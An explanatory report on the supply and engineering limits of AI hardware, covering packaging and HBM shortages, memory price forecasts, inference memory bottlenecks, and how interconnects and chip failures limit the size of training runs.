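At first, packaging was the component in shortest supply. By Epoch AI's estimates, the four designers used 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC quickly expanded its CoWoS capacity, from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a month at the end of 2025, and the designers' share fell to 83–86% in the last three quarters of 2025.

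By contrast, the share of HBM used by the four designers rose from 64–68% through 2024 to 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. US export controls had largely shut Chinese buyers out of the market, which freed up supply, but American demand grew even faster, mainly because each chip carried more memory. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 in an H100.

At $15 per gigabyte, and counting the memory lost in failed packages, the 9.7 million B300s in the calculation above would need about $44 billion of HBM, while the entire HBM market in 2025 was worth about $35 billion. The same number of B200s, with 192 gigabytes each, would need just under $30 billion. Nvidia's move from the B200 to the B300 was therefore enough to turn an adequate supply of memory into a shortage, with no change in the number of chips.

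The supply of logic wafers is likely to tighten next because AI chips are all moving to the 3-nanometre process. Global output in 2025 was about 1.4 million 3-nanometre wafers and 2.4 million 5-nanometre wafers. The four AI chip designers used about 10% of that total, or 380,000 wafers, many of them 5-nanometre. If all of those had been 3-nanometre wafers, they would have taken up 27% of that year's 3-nanometre supply, and doubling the number of chips would have taken up more than half. At that level, the designers would find it harder to outbid other customers, including Apple, which Epoch AI thinks used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four designers combined.

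### Capacity in late 2026

By mid-2026, both logic chips and packaging were in short supply. On TSMC's July earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. He welcomed competition from Intel's packaging technology, EMIB, because customers who package elsewhere still buy TSMC's wafers. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found that 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS packaging capacity was still short in September. Nvidia and Apple were taking most of it, and Amazon's share of 3-nanometre wafers was growing.

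Forecasts for CoWoS vary widely because they come from analysts and unnamed suppliers. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI uses 90,000–110,000 wafers a month, while Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* cites a forecast of 120,000–130,000 from the research firm TrendForce. Forecasts beyond 2026 appear in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises a Taiwanese news report.

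| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–130,000 | Epoch AI, Tom's Hardware |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

The low figure for 2026 is about 30% above the midpoint of the 2025 range, and the high figure is about 85% above it. The figures for 2027 and 2028 are plans that TSMC has not confirmed.

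New logic capacity takes longer. TSMC decided in October 2026 to build another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028, as Liu reported in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. That is about a year and a half, on a site where TSMC already has staff, suppliers and a working process to copy. TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022 and now expects production in the third quarter of 2027, nearly five years later. 张's transcript also lists a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan due in the first half of 2027 and one in Japan due in 2028. In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work and expects to more than double its yearly 2-nanometre capacity in 2027.

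Developing an entirely new process, building the capacity for it and reaching high volume takes longer still, five to seven years by TSMC's estimate. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He said he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

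### Why suppliers expand cautiously

The simplest reason is cost. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, about 35% of the revenue it expects for the year. Advanced processes account for 70–80% of the budget, while packaging, testing, mask making and other items share 10–20%. A fab ordered now will start earning money in 2028 at the earliest and must then stay busy for years. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Tom's Hardware that chipmakers fear that in seven or eight years they will have capacity they cannot use.

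Orders are also an unreliable guide to demand. When chips are scarce, customers order the same parts from several suppliers and cancel the extra orders once supply improves. Memory makers have been through several such booms and busts. Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein told Tom's Hardware that chip executives' actual visibility into demand is "precisely zero". Wei made a similar point in July, saying that he believes what each customer tells him, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore discounts customers' forecasts and checks the progress of their data centres, so that its chips do not end up in storage.

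Even a confident supplier has to wait for machines. ASML is the only source of EUV tools, and an analyst on TSMC's July call noted that ASML had just announced an expansion of EUV capacity for 2028. Chen reported that month that packaging tools took at least seven to nine months to arrive. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottleneck from its toolmakers, but by October it called equipment supply tight.

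Caution about expanding capacity explains the shortage less well now than it did a year ago. Around the end of 2025, Bajarin said of wafer capacity that "nobody's scaling up". By October 2026 TSMC had nearly 20 plants under construction, and 张 cites forecasts from Goldman Sachs and UBS that the company will invest $85–90 billion in 2027. Most of that money will not produce chips until 2028 or later, so supply in 2027 depends largely on decisions TSMC made when it was more cautious.

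### Dependence on Taiwan

Most of this production takes place on one island, Taiwan, which has frequent earthquakes and which China claims as its territory. Short interruptions do limited damage. After a major earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its tools running again within ten hours, though it had to scrap some wafers.

A blockade or a war could stop production for much longer. AI companies could keep running and training models on the chips already in data centres, but the supply of new chips would soon run out. If the fabs stopped while the packaging lines kept running, wafers that had already left the fabs would provide new chips for about ten weeks. If packaging stopped too, buyers would have little beyond existing stock. Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods in January 2026, valued at cost. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of Nvidia's inventory to GPUs and estimates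 that Nvidia used $13.4 billion of chip components in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, the finished GPUs amounted to about six weeks of production, and some were older models made for China.

Other manufacturers could not quickly fill the gap. A design for TSMC's process will not work in another company's fab, so engineers would have to redo the circuits, layout and tests. Wei says it takes about five years to adopt a new manufacturing technology and reach high volume. He has an interest in saying so, but even a much faster switch would take years. Samsung, Intel and a few others have about 10% of the world's advanced logic capacity, roughly the share that AI chips used in 2025. Even if their fabs could use TSMC's designs, they would have had to turn away every other customer to make all of that year's AI processors. Packaging would be harder to replace than logic, because virtually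 all high-end AI chips use CoWoS.

TSMC's expansion abroad reduces this dependence only slowly. The company has committed $265 billion to Arizona, including packaging plants, but has given no firm schedule for the latest $100 billion. According to AsiaAI.FYI, some wafers made in Arizona may still have to go to Taiwan to become finished chips until enough of those packaging plants open. TSMC plans 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six elsewhere.

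## How memory speed and memory supply limit models

Other companies, mostly in South Korea, make the high-bandwidth memory that TSMC joins to each processor, and by late 2025 AI chips were using nearly all of the supply. Designers keep adding more memory to each chip because much of the work of running a model is limited by the memory's speed and capacity, and hardly at all by the processor's speed.

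### The roofline rule

A chip can usually calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* expresses this as a rule, named after its graph, a slope that levels off into a flat roof:

achievable speed = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a job does for each byte it moves. The roofline's slope meets its flat roof where the intensity equals the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. For an H100 with 16-bit numbers, that is 989 trillion FLOP/s divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 FLOP per byte. If a job does fewer operations per byte, the multipliers wait for data. The roofline is an upper limit, and in practice H100s reach only about 80–85% of their peak even on jobs that suit them.

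Each 16-bit weight in a language model takes up two bytes, and the chip does two operations with it for each token. The intensity therefore equals the number of tokens the chip processes each time it reads the weights, and an H100 must process about 300 tokens at once to keep its multipliers busy. Switching both weights and arithmetic to 8 bits hardly changes the number of tokens needed, because the intensity for a given number of tokens and the chip's peak speed both double.

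Memory has generally improved more slowly than arithmetic, a trend engineers call the memory wall. From the H100 to Rubin, peak 8-bit speed rose 8.8-fold, memory bandwidth 5.7-fold and memory capacity 3.6-fold. With 8-bit numbers, Rubin must process about 455 tokens at once to keep its arithmetic units busy while it reads a model's weights from memory. With 16-bit numbers, bandwidth grew faster than arithmetic, because peak speed rose only about fourfold.

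### Training, reading and writing

Training easily meets this requirement. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a batch of 512 texts, each 4,096 tokens long, spread over 128 GPUs. Each GPU processes about 16,000 tokens per step, more than 50 times the number an H100 needs.

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the chip can process thousands of them together, as in training. In the second, called decoding, the model writes its answer. Each new token depends on the one before, so for a single user the chip must read all the weights to produce each token.

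Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, which makes 70 gigabytes, and a chip with a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, like Nvidia's B300. If the chip could hold nothing back and read at full speed all the time, it would write

8,000 gigabytes per second ÷ 70 gigabytes per token ≈ 114 tokens per second

Suppose the chip's peak speed is 5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Each token takes 1.4 × 10^11 operations (two per parameter), so at 114 tokens per second the chip runs at 0.3% of its peak. Doubling the memory speed would double the writing speed for this user, but a faster processor would not help.

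Reading a prompt, unlike writing a response, is limited by the chip's computing speed rather than its memory speed. A prompt of 8,000 tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^15 operations, or 0.22 seconds at peak speed, and the chip could read the model's weights from memory 25 times in that period. Writing 8,000 tokens would take at least 70 seconds. Because the two phases strain different parts of the chip, operators often run them on separate servers.

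### Batches and the key-value cache

With ten users in a batch, the chip could generate 1,140 tokens per second in total, and each user would still get 114. By the roofline rule, the total keeps growing in proportion to the number of users up to about 310, when the multipliers are fully busy and the chip generates over 35,000 tokens per second.

Real chips rarely get there because each conversation also needs memory of its own. For every token, the model computes a "key", which later tokens use to find relevant text, and a "value", the information they take from it. The chip stores both so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. This store is the key-value cache, and its size is

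bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128. Storing the keys and values at 8 bits per number takes about 164 kilobytes per token, or 5.4 gigabytes for a conversation of 32,768 tokens. How To Scale Your Model calculates that 240 such conversations would need 1.3 terabytes, about 18 times as much memory as the model's weights.

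If the chip in the example has 288 gigabytes of memory, it can hold the weights and the caches for 40 of these conversations. It must read the weights and all 40 caches at every step.

| Users and length of conversation | Data read per step (gigabytes) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user, almost no cache | 70 | 114 | 114 |
| 40 users, almost no cache | 70 | 114 | 4,570 |
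| 160 users, 8,192 tokens each | 285 | 28 | 4,500 |
| 40 users, 32,768 tokens each | 285 | 28 | 1,120 |

Making conversations four times longer cuts the chip's output to a quarter. Larger batches don't solve this, because users can't share a cache. Patel and Singh point out that the work of processing the cache stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size. With Llama 3 70B, the example chip does about 16 operations per byte of cache, but it needs 625 per byte to reach its peak. AI agents have long contexts, so running them moves operators towards the bottom row of the table.

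### What model and chip designers do about it

The most common remedy is to shrink the cache. Llama 3 70B has 64 attention heads that share eight sets of keys and values. Without sharing, a 32,768-token conversation would take 43 gigabytes, and the chip could hold only five such conversations. Sharing one set among all the heads would make the cache eight times smaller than it is now, with some loss of quality. Patel and Singh report that DeepSeek's compression makes the cache about ten times smaller than in the original design, with comparable or better quality. However, the compression makes the model more complicated.

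Mixture-of-experts models divide most of their weights into blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion per token. This speeds up a single user's answer because the chip reads only the weights used for each token. But the memory has to hold every expert, and in a large batch different tokens use different experts, so the chip reads nearly all of them. Each expert then works on only a fraction of the batch, and Mixtral needs roughly four times as many users as an ordinary model to keep the multipliers busy. The design therefore takes up more of the scarce memory to save arithmetic that is already plentiful during decoding.

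Quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits, makes models faster and smaller. At 4 bits the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 gigabytes, and the limit for one user rises to about 229 tokens per second. The gain for an operator can be larger. How To Scale Your Model estimates that Llama 3 70B, running on the fewest TPUs that will hold it, could serve 0.27 requests per second per chip with 16-bit numbers and 1.72 with 4-bit numbers. The rate is more than six times as high because the model needs a quarter of the chips and those chips have room for more conversations. According to the textbook, real figures may be about half of these. Quantisation also reduces accuracy, especially for models with extreme values.

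Some inference chips, such as Cerebras's, keep the weights on the processor instead of in HBM, which leaves less room for data. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) concludes that chips with only on-chip memory cannot hold enough for language models. Operators can link several chips, but that is expensive. The 70-gigabyte model and just three of the long conversations would fill two of Cerebras's wafer-sized processors.

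Another idea is to stack flash memory, the kind that stores files in phones, in the same way as HBM. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), SanDisk first proposed this "high-bandwidth flash" and SK Hynix later helped develop it. Flash holds far more data than HBM in the same space, but its cells wear out with repeated writes. It therefore suits weights, which rarely change, better than caches, which change with every token. *FlashAccel* (2026) calls this wear the main concern about storing caches in flash.

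All these methods work around the model writing one token at a time. *Challenges and Research Directions* suggests that a language model that avoided this, as image generators do, could greatly simplify the hardware.

### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM consists of DRAM, the same kind of working memory that PCs and phones use. The manufacturer grinds the DRAM dies thin, etches thousands of vertical holes through each one and fills them with metal to make wires. It then stacks 8 or 12 dies, sometimes more, on a base die that handles data traffic with the processor. A Rubin GPU has eight stacks of 36 gigabytes each. Each stack has 2,048 data connections, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module. Each connection carries about 9.4 gigabits per second, so one stack delivers 2.4 terabytes per second and all eight deliver 19.2.

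HBM uses more silicon than ordinary DRAM for the same capacity. The vertical wires and extra circuits take up space on each die, and a single bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of twelve layers had a 99% chance of working, only about 89% of the stacks would work. Micron has said that its HBM3E, the generation before Rubin's HBM4, takes about three times as many wafers as standard DDR5 memory for the same number of bits. At that ratio, a factory that switches to HBM loses three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM it gains.

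SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that all three acknowledge having favoured HBM, and that SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier, has shifted furthest towards it.

Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from about half of the component cost of leading AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. The four largest chip designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

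### The shortage and its effects

The HBM shortage of 2025 became a general memory shortage in 2026. Contract prices for DRAM rose by about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, according to Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), which reports a TrendForce forecast of another 20% in the fourth. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a TrendForce forecast of 10–15% for ordinary DRAM. Even a 10% rise would bring prices to almost 2.8 times their first-quarter level. Herbst's *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (2026) reports that one common part, a DDR5 chip holding 16 gigabits, cost $48 in September 2026, up from $8.70 eleven months earlier.

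TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027* (2026) puts the shortfall behind these increases at only 1–2% for DRAM in 2026. Prices can still rise steeply because a server without memory is useless, so buyers will pay a lot for the last few chips. High prices have also forced phone and PC makers to buy less, which keeps the measured shortfall down.

At $48, the DDR5 chip costs $3 per gigabit. Epoch AI estimates that HBM cost $15 per gigabyte in 2025, or less than $2 per gigabit. HBM prices lagged because manufacturers set them in yearly contracts. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026) reports that TrendForce found some ordinary server memory had become more profitable than HBM, so manufacturers no longer have much reason to favour HBM unless its price rises too. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes'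 *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The 288 gigabytes in one Rubin GPU would then cost between $6,900 and $12,700, compared with about $4,300 at the 2025 price.

Memory is starting to crowd out other equipment in cloud companies' budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capital spending rises by 98% and 50% respectively. These figures imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027. That would be a drastic change during a building boom, so the 68% estimate may prove too high. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that some manufacturers have already raised server prices by up to 45%, months after customers signed contracts.

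Makers of consumer devices have less money to bid for memory. Herbst cites a forecast from the research firm IDC that smartphone shipments will fall 16.7% in 2026, and reports that Apple cut component orders for its newest phones after raising their starting prices by $100. Some PCs now come with less memory at the same price. The supply of PC memory may shrink further in 2027 as manufacturers move production to server parts, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). Buyers with supply contracts may also run short. Gerry Chen, chief executive of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, said that its suppliers were not delivering enough under their contracts and that it was buying the rest on the open market for 30–50% more.

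The shortage is also changing AI chips. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that HBM bit output will grow 50–60% in 2027, less than demand. Nvidia had planned to use 12-layer stacks for Rubin Ultra, its next GPU, but by August it was also considering 8-layer stacks. With the shorter stacks, the memory dies for two GPUs would be enough for three.

For the chip in the earlier example, the change would cut memory from 288 to 192 gigabytes, leaving room for 22 long conversations instead of 40. Three of these smaller-memory chips would use the same total memory as two of the originals, but hold 66 conversations instead of 80. They would generate more tokens, about 2,800 per second in total compared with about 2,250, because bandwidth depends on the number of stacks, not their height. They would also have 50% more arithmetic speed for training, if TSMC could supply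 the extra silicon and packaging. A memory shortage therefore need not reduce the number of AI chips in proportion, though chips with less memory are less suitable for long tasks.

### When the shortage might end

Memory makers expect the shortage to last. SK Hynix chief executive Kwak Noh-jung predicted in July that 2027 would be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). The company has since signed long-term agreements covering over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into multi-year contracts (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*).

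Analysts are less united. IDC (2026) expects a long imbalance and attributes it partly to manufacturers' "deliberate supply discipline". Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, is the most optimistic about 2027 because it expects DRAM capacity to grow and demand to shift (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). TrendForce lowered its 2027 sales forecast in November but still expects DRAM revenue to grow by 69% (권, 2026, *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*).

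| Forecaster | Date (2026) | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | June | Imbalance lasts beyond 2027 in key segments | IDC |
| Samsung | July | Worse in 2027 than in 2026, and lasts through 2028 | Chen |
| Sigmaintell | September | Gap narrows significantly in 2027, with a possible downturn in 2029 | Chiang |
| SK Hynix | October | Could last through 2030 | Ganglani |
| Team Group | November | Worst until mid-2027, with balance in late 2028 at the earliest | Herbst |
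| Counterpoint | November | Prices stabilise around mid-2027 | EconoTimes |
| TrendForce | November | DRAM stays short in 2027, but prices may level off in the second half | 권 |

Some of these forecasts conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. For example, prices can stop rising while memory is still scarce. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027, which EconoTimes lists, show smaller increases each quarter but still add up to a rise of 8–31% over the year. Prices would "stabilise" at several times their 2025 level.

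The October forecast *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. This more likely describes the supply left for customers without long-term contracts than total output, which the manufacturers are working to expand.

The case for a shortage throughout 2027 is strong because it rests mainly on construction schedules. TrendForce expects new DRAM plants to start raising output in the second half of 2027 but not to make a substantial difference until 2028. Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, similarly expects new factories in late 2027 or 2028. Flash should become easier to buy sooner. TrendForce expects flash output to grow 25–30% in 2027 and prices to start falling in the first quarter. That would make high-bandwidth flash more attractive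 if engineers can get it to work.

The years after 2027 are much harder to predict. Memory makers benefit when customers believe in a long shortage and sign long contracts, so their forecasts for 2028–2030 deserve some suspicion. They are also investing cautiously. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter alone. Shih notes that every past memory boom has ended once the new supply arrived, and *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' worries that this one will end the same way. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending.

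Demand had a small test in the fourth quarter of 2026, when some Chinese cloud companies that were short of GPUs and held large stocks of parts cut their orders for 2027. North American companies quickly bought the DRAM that the Chinese companies had given up, but their extra orders for flash were smaller than the Chinese cuts. Buyers were therefore still waiting for DRAM at very high prices, but most of that demand comes from a few cloud companies, some of which already spend more cash than they bring in. If those companies cut back just as the new plants open in 2028, the shortage could end well before SK Hynix expects.

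## How networks between chips limit the size of a training run

Better memory makes each chip faster, but no chip could train a leading model alone. A single H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 40,000 years to do the arithmetic used to train Grok 4. Developers therefore divide a training run among many thousands of chips. These chips must exchange data constantly, because each layer works on the previous layer's results and each update to the weights depends on the whole batch of text.

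### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Each group then calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that show which way to adjust each weight and by how much. The groups add up their gradients once per step so that every copy changes in the same way. The amount of data they exchange in each step depends on the size of the model, not on the amount of text processed.

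Tensor parallelism splits each table of weights among several chips. Each chip has only part of a layer's result, so the chips must add up their parts before the next layer can start. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count four such sums for every pair of weight tables, two on the way forward through the model and two on the way back (*Data movement limits to frontier model training*, 2024). Engineers usually keep this traffic inside one server or rack, where the links are fastest.

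Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips. The chips exchange little data, just one list of intermediate results per token, but the later chips sit idle until the earlier ones finish. Engineers shorten the wait by splitting the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. With p stages and m microbatches, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. For eight stages, that is 47% with eight microbatches and 10% with 64. Newer schedules fill almost all the gaps by postponing calculations whose results no other stage needs yet.

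Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. The chips send each token's intermediate results to the experts the model picks for it. If too many tokens go to one expert, the other chips have to wait for the chip that holds it.

Large runs combine these methods. If eight chips share each layer, 16 such groups form a pipeline, and the developer runs 128 copies of that pipeline, the run uses 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips.

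### The cost of adding up a gradient

Links between racks are several times slower than links inside a rack. In Nvidia's GB200 racks, from the generation before Rubin, each GPU connects to other racks through one 400-gigabit port, which carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction.

Chips commonly add up their gradients with a method called ring all-reduce. The n chips form a ring and cut their data into n pieces. At each step, every chip sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. After n − 1 steps each chip holds the full total for one piece, and another n − 1 steps carry all the totals round the ring. Each step moves 1/n of the data, so

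time = 2(n − 1)/n × data size ÷ link speed

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, with two bytes of gradient for each, and each copy of the model is spread across 1,000 chips. Each chip holds 2 gigabytes of the gradient. To combine gradients across many copies, each chip sends almost twice that much data, or about 4 gigabytes. This takes about 0.08 seconds over a link of 50 gigabytes per second, but about nine minutes over a home internet connection that uploads 60 megabits per second.

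The exchange takes 0.07 seconds with eight copies and 0.08 with a thousand, so the time hardly depends on the number of copies. Chips can also avoid waiting for the exchange by sending the gradient for some layers while they calculate the rest, but only as long as the calculation takes longer than the exchange. If a step takes two seconds and the developer spreads the same batch over 50 times as many chips, the calculation shrinks to 0.04 seconds while the exchange still takes 0.08, so the chips would be idle half the time.

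Even a tiny message takes about a microsecond to arrive, so the 200,000 steps needed to sum gradients around a ring of 100,000 chips would add 0.2 seconds of delay. Large clusters therefore sum gradients in stages or do some of the addition in the network switches.

### The limit on a run of fixed length

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run could get if it had to finish in three months. Within that limit, a run with ten times the computation needs about ten times as many chips. Adding them would be easy if the batch, the text processed before each correction to the model, could also grow tenfold. But above a certain "critical batch size", more text only refines a correction that was already accurate enough, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every multiplication instead.

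As developers split a training run across more chips, each chip gets a smaller piece of the work, and smaller pieces need more data for each operation. A piece resembles a cube, with the arithmetic proportional to its volume and the data moved proportional to its surface area. Halving the sides cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. Eventually the links and memory can't move data as fast as the chips can process it.

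Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that on H100 clusters, utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when training runs exceed about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for ordinary models or 7 × 10^28 for mixture-of-experts models. The lower figure is 40 times the training compute of Grok 4. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, leading runs would reach that size around the end of 2027.

A developer could push past that point by buying more chips and using them less efficiently, but delay would eventually stop the run from growing at all. The paper assumes that each multiplication, including its message, takes at least 9 microseconds. A model with 100 pairs of weight tables needs 400 sequential multiplications per step, so each step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and a three-month run can fit at most about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per batch, the run would process about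 9 × 10^15 tokens. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 4 × 10^14 parameters, which takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Both thresholds are rough, because they depend on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Doubling the batch quadruples the largest possible run. The assumed batch size is also the most outdated part of the estimate. DeepSeek trained V3 with batches of up to 63 million tokens, about 16 times what the paper assumed. In the simplest version of the formula, that would raise both thresholds about 250-fold, if such large batches waste little text. Research by Bergsma and colleagues (2025) suggests that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of training text, so larger runs could use larger batches still.

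Hardware has also improved. The fast links that joined eight H100s in a server now join 72 GPUs in a rack. Links out of the rack have become at least four times faster since the H100, roughly matching the speedup in the chips' 16-bit arithmetic. Faster chips also help because the developer needs fewer of them and can give each a larger piece of work. The efficient limit is therefore probably well above 2 × 10^28 FLOP today, though only much larger runs than any published so far could confirm it.

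### Optical links

Copper cables can carry data at in-rack speeds for only a metre or two, which is one reason the fastest links stop at the edge of the rack. For longer distances, devices called transceivers turn electrical signals into light and back, which adds expense and uses power. Chipmakers are now moving this conversion into the same package as the switch chip. Nvidia announced such switches in 2025 and said they would use 3.5 times less power for the optical connections. Chen and colleagues list optical links among the main directions for AI hardware over the next decade.

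Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model suggests what such links could achieve. If any number of H100s could communicate at the speed of the links inside a server, the efficient limit for ordinary models would rise from 2 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP. If all delays were also ten times shorter, it would rise to 5 × 10^31 FLOP. More bandwidth alone therefore raises the limit 20-fold. The rest of the increase depends on shorter delays, and optics can't remove delay entirely. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, which is more than half of the 9 microseconds assumed for each multiplication.

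### When chips fail

The same model does not include chip failures. One broken GPU can stop thousands of others that need its results. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. Meta attributed most of them to hardware.

That works out to one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years. Dividing this figure by the number of chips gives the time between interruptions for the whole cluster, so 100,000 equally reliable GPUs would have one about every 30 minutes. Developers are already building larger clusters, such as the gigawatt-scale one behind Meta's Muse models, described in *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026). By Nvidia's planning figure, a gigawatt can power about 400,000 Rubin GPUs. At the Llama 3 rate, a cluster of that size would be interrupted about every eight minutes.

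Developers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and restart from it after a failure. If repairs and repeated work take ten minutes per failure, the Llama 3 cluster would lose about 5% of its time, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose 25%, and one of 400,000 would lose more than half. Larger clusters therefore need either much faster recovery or a way to keep training without the broken part.

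Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google (2026) tested both remedies in a simulation, comparing three designs in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. In the first, a failure stops the whole run. In the second, the run pauses briefly and continues without the affected chips. The third divides the chips into eight groups that train separately and share updates in the background, so a failure stops only one group. The table shows the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful work.

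| Simulated chips | Whole run stops | Run continues without the failed part | Eight separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The simulation assumed one failure per chip per year, almost six times the Llama 3 rate, so its 150,000 chips failed about as often as 870,000 chips would at the Llama 3 rate. Training on separate groups of chips did not noticeably harm the model. With failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 69.7 for the second design. The researchers trained real models of up to 9 billion parameters on thousands of chips, so the method has not been tested at the scale where it would matter most.

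### One run across several sites

A developer that can't get enough power in one place can link several data centres. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join sites across regions. Google has already split the training of Gemini 2.5 among neighbouring buildings, and in 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*.

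Epoch AI also worked out what it would take to do a far larger run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. The run would use 3.7 million GPUs at 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would use data parallelism, exchanging gradients over 4,800 kilometres of private fibre, which inspectors could in principle tap to check what the chips were doing. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, so its gradient would be 144 terabytes. Sending it at 750 terabytes per second in each direction would take about 0.19 seconds, plus 0.024 seconds for the signal to travel.

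Each batch would take 4.8 seconds to process, so the exchange would lengthen the run by less than 5% even if the chips were idle during it. The links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

That result depends heavily on using batches of 1.1 billion tokens, a size that Epoch AI extrapolated from Bergsma and colleagues' research. With DeepSeek's batch size of 63 million tokens, the chips would finish each batch in 0.27 seconds, and the exchange could add about 80% to the length of the run unless the chips kept calculating during it. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power, because several sites require more permits and engineering and have more links that can fail.

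### Communicating less often

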